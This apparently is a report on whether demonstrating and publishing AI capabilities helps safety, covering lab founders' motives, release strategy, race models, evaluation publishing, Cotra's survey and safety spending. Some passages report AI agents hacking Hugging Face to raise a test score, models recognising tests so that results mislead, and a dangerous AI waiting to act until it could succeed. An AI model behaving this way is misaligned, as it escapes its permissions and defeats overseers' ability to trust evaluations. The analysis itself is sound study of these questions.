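Some people have advanced AI partly so that others would believe their warnings about its dangers. Anthropic published a conversation in which its co-founders recall scaling up language models at OpenAI before they left to start the company. Amodei says the whole reason for scaling was that earlier models weren't smart enough for RLHF to work on them. Another founder adds, and Amodei agrees, that the scaling research belonged to OpenAI's safety team, which thought forecasting AI trends would help people take the team and safety seriously.

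The founders were right that scaling would get attention. GPT-3 came out of this work, and Krueger dates the surge of interest in alignment to the same year. But the research also gave investors a reason to buy chips, and it is hard to believe that the founders needed GPT-3 only for credibility. They were also running a very valuable AI company when they described their motives, which gave them a reason to remember the safety motive best.

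The same conversation describes a way of gaining respect without making any model more capable. In 2016 Amodei, Olah and others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of open research problems. One of the founders remembers it as almost a political project. He talked to about 20 researchers at Google to build support for publishing it. The aim was for credible people from several institutions to put their names to it. He thinks the choice of problems hasn't held up that well, but that the paper mattered because it established that there was something real to discuss.

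(Demonstrations did work on individuals. Amodei recruited the physicist Jared Kaplan by showing him one AI result after another until Kaplan agreed that the methods were very general. Another founder was a journalist who drew graphs of progress on the photograph contest that AlexNet had won, and tried to get stories about it published. People thought he was mad. He left journalism for AI in 2016, and still has emails telling him it was the worst mistake of his life. Both men ended up at a company that does a great deal of capability work as well as safety research.)

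In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, OpenAI argued for showing capabilities to everyone. It said a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one, because releasing each system as it comes gives people and governments time to understand it, feel its benefits and drawbacks, and write rules while the stakes are fairly low. This applies the overhang argument to public understanding. OpenAI also acknowledged that releases could speed up an unsafe race, and promised to change its plans significantly if the drawbacks came to outweigh the benefits.

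The argument suits a company that makes money from releases, but that doesn't make it wrong. ChatGPT did more to make governments pay attention to AI than years of essays had. But OpenAI's gradual release to the public was also an abrupt shock to its competitors.

In 2019, OpenAI at first published only a smaller version of GPT-2, for fear that people would use the full model for deception and abuse. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* quotes the company later calling this "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that releasing GPT-2 in stages already followed the gradual approach OpenAI now recommends, and that many safety experts had welcomed it given what was known at the time.

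By 2026 OpenAI was at least talking about the change of plan it had promised. Axios reported that, after the Hugging Face hack, Altman said on a podcast that the company might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* proposes an organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when one is needed. The same document sets out OpenAI's plan to automate a significant fraction of its own research by March 2028, so the company wants to be able to slow down but plans to keep going in the meantime.

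### When rivals should know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager built a mathematical model of a technology race in which each competitor can go faster by cutting corners on safety. In their model, learning a rival's capabilities can calm a developer who wrongly believes it is behind. But if two developers learn that they are evenly matched, each may cut corners to gain a small lead.

Which effect is larger depends on how "decisive" the race is, meaning how reliably the more capable competitor wins. If the outcome is mostly luck, nobody gains much by taking risks, and the race is safe whatever anyone knows. As capability matters more, the race is at first most dangerous when each side knows only its own level. It is most dangerous with public knowledge of everyone's level only when the race is highly decisive.

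OpenAI rushed to solve the Navier-Stokes problem after an exaggerated rumour about a rival, an example of a developer wrongly believing it is behind. Accurate public information might have prevented that rush, though solving a mathematical problem is a much smaller prize than the ones in the model.

The race may also become more decisive as AI takes over AI research, since a small lead could then grow quickly. The model would then favour secrecy just when outsiders most need information. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too much on any one model, including theirs. Their model also leaves out the people this report is mostly about, since nobody in it decides to fund safety research after seeing what a rival has built.

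### Publishing capability evaluations

Publishing a capability evaluation, a test of what an AI system can do, is a more modest demonstration than releasing a product, because the system already exists. But it shows developers where to improve, and it may attract investment by revealing that a model is better than people thought.

Christiano's wild guess in 2023 was that sharing information about what language models can do does 5 to 10 times more good than harm. He was writing at the request of an evaluation team he had helped start, which later became METR. His main reason was that the information reaches different people from the ones who speed AI up. Engineers who build language models already have a feel for what the models can do, so a careful report adds little to what they know, but it can inform legislators and outside researchers, who lack that feel. He also argued that enthusiasts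 were already pushing so hard that chips and trained staff were running short, so a few more enthusiasts would make little difference. Governments, however, seem to act only when the facts are clear and widely agreed.

He also thought that underestimating a model is one of the easiest ways to have an accident. A company might assume that its model can't tell a test from real use, and so trust the results of a test that the model recognized. That worry was reasonable in 2023. By 2026, Coxon cited models' ability to detect tests as one of his reasons for alarm.

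Later events have counted against another part of the argument. Christiano expected agents made from language models to be unusually safe because they would work in small steps that people could follow, and he thought they might become as useful as people before they seriously exploited flaws in their goals. Habryka agreed that sharing information was good overall but rejected this part. He predicted that companies would train agents on whole complicated tasks, which would make their reasoning harder to inspect. Companies did train them that way, and OpenAI's agents later hacked Hugging Face for the sake of a test score. Another commenter pointed out that the case for publishing evaluations holds even if agents are unsafe, as long as outsiders learn something important.

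One reader also worried that companies would compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous abilities, to prove their model the most capable. He suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. The team replied that it had done something similar by reporting how many agents had completed each task. METR has since begun giving named models scores that newspapers and investors can compare. Another reader suggested considering what people would try anyway. Testing a reckless kind of agent in a controlled setting does little harm if hobbyists are about to build it, but building a better one than they would have managed could do more.

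Some of the predicted benefits have occurred. Two measures of AI capability were among Berger's reasons for taking short timelines more seriously, though he was also watching the models themselves. Nobody has collected similar evidence on the harms, such as cases where a company improved a model because an outside evaluation exposed a weakness.

The question came up again in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on unusually good access to the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to describe in general terms what was missing.

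Publishing the conclusion and withholding the evidence is a sensible compromise if one trusts the evaluator. But Christiano's case relied on convincing people who don't already agree, and a sceptic can easily dismiss a conclusion without evidence. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so outsiders can't tell how many were made for safety.

### Cotra's survey

Before Open Philanthropy issued its calls for proposals in November 2023, Ajeya Cotra asked other people in the field whether she should go ahead, because she was worried about the unilateralist's curse. If twenty people can each act alone, and each judges separately whether the action is a good idea, the most optimistic person decides for everybody and is also the most likely to be wrong. One remedy is to ask the others what they think first.

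Cotra sent the survey to 47 people. She wrote in her email that she expected the work to shorten timelines to superhuman AI, but that this harm was smaller than the benefit of convincing people that timelines were short, if they were, and of making it possible to tie precautions to what a model can do.

| Answer, all things considered | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
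| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Of the 30 people who answered, 25 were in favour. They were less sure at first instinct, when 16 liked the idea and 11 felt torn. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, the 25 in favour would still have been a narrow majority of the 47.

The choice of respondents matters more. Cotra picked fairly senior people who had worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI for several years. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy researchers and people close to Yudkowsky's institute. She also looked for independent thinkers, and 25 of the 30 rated their own independence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The respondents who agreed to be named include colleagues from Open Philanthropy, Anthropic's Kaplan and Hubinger, and Cotra's husband, Christiano. She disclosed the marriage and barred his organisation's evaluation team from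 applying for the money.

So it is a good survey of what leading people in AI safety thought, which is what she needed to know, but weaker evidence about whether they were right. Most had spent years trying to persuade others that AI was dangerous, and would naturally like a project that seemed likely to help. A survey of people who think the danger is exaggerated, or of those who would ban the technology outright, might have had different results.

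Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered "no idea". He accepted that society probably needs to see what AI can do, but he didn't think anyone had a workable plan for what to do after finding a dangerous ability. He feared that evaluations would miss the real problems and make people feel safe, and would rather have put the effort into hard limits on capabilities. His objection challenges the wake-up effect as a strategy, because alarming people is of limited use if they haven't agreed on what to do next.

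Habryka leaned positive, perhaps surprisingly given his estimate for ChatGPT. He thought that small experiments costing under $1 million were probably fine, but that a $5 million project to train a leading model on many game environments would be bad because it would amount to capability research. He was also unconvinced by arguments that humanity is better placed to handle powerful AI now than it would be later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was positive, but thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time.

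### How much of the investment would go to alignment

On 11 December 2022, eleven days after ChatGPT's release, Christiano and Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour discussed how AI companies would behave as the danger became clearer. Christiano predicted that alignment would get 5–50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Alfour expected 1–5%. He also doubted that the money would achieve much, because funders can't easily recognise good alignment research. He thought it would be hard to tell real alignment spending from public relations.

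Later figures are closer to Alfour's range, though none quite measures what the two men had in mind. The best is Anthropic's own estimate that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13–20 July, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development done by AI itself used about 12%. The safety share only just reaches Christiano's range, at a company with a reputation for taking safety more seriously than its competitors. The estimate also covers only one week, which ended the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its numbers to change if developers agreed to slow down together, and that outside evaluators will monitor them.

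Staff numbers are lower still. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, calls the investment in safety jobs a rounding error. Mentat's summary of her column, *Safety's rounding error*, reports that roughly 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work on safety, or 3.4%. About 200 of them are at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves around 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. McAleese had counted 70 safety researchers at those two companies in 2025, so Olson either found people he had missed or used a broader definition.

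Publications are less useful for this purpose. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. But readers pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts are on a separate site that Finke left out, and that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Safety's share of published work can therefore rise simply because a company publishes less of its other research.

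Christiano could reply that his forecast depended on how severe the risks looked, and that they did not look severe to most people until the summer of 2026. If so, the share should rise from now on, and Anthropic has promised figures that would show whether it does.

Christiano and Alfour also disagreed about whether AI would give convincing warning signs. Christiano expected AI systems to misbehave openly before they could get away with it, and thought this would convince the leading companies. He expected a delay of three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in his typical bad scenario. Alfour thought a dangerous AI would wait until it could succeed, and that lab failures would convince nobody. The response to the Hugging Face hack was closer to Christiano's prediction, but the training pauses that followed lasted only weeks.
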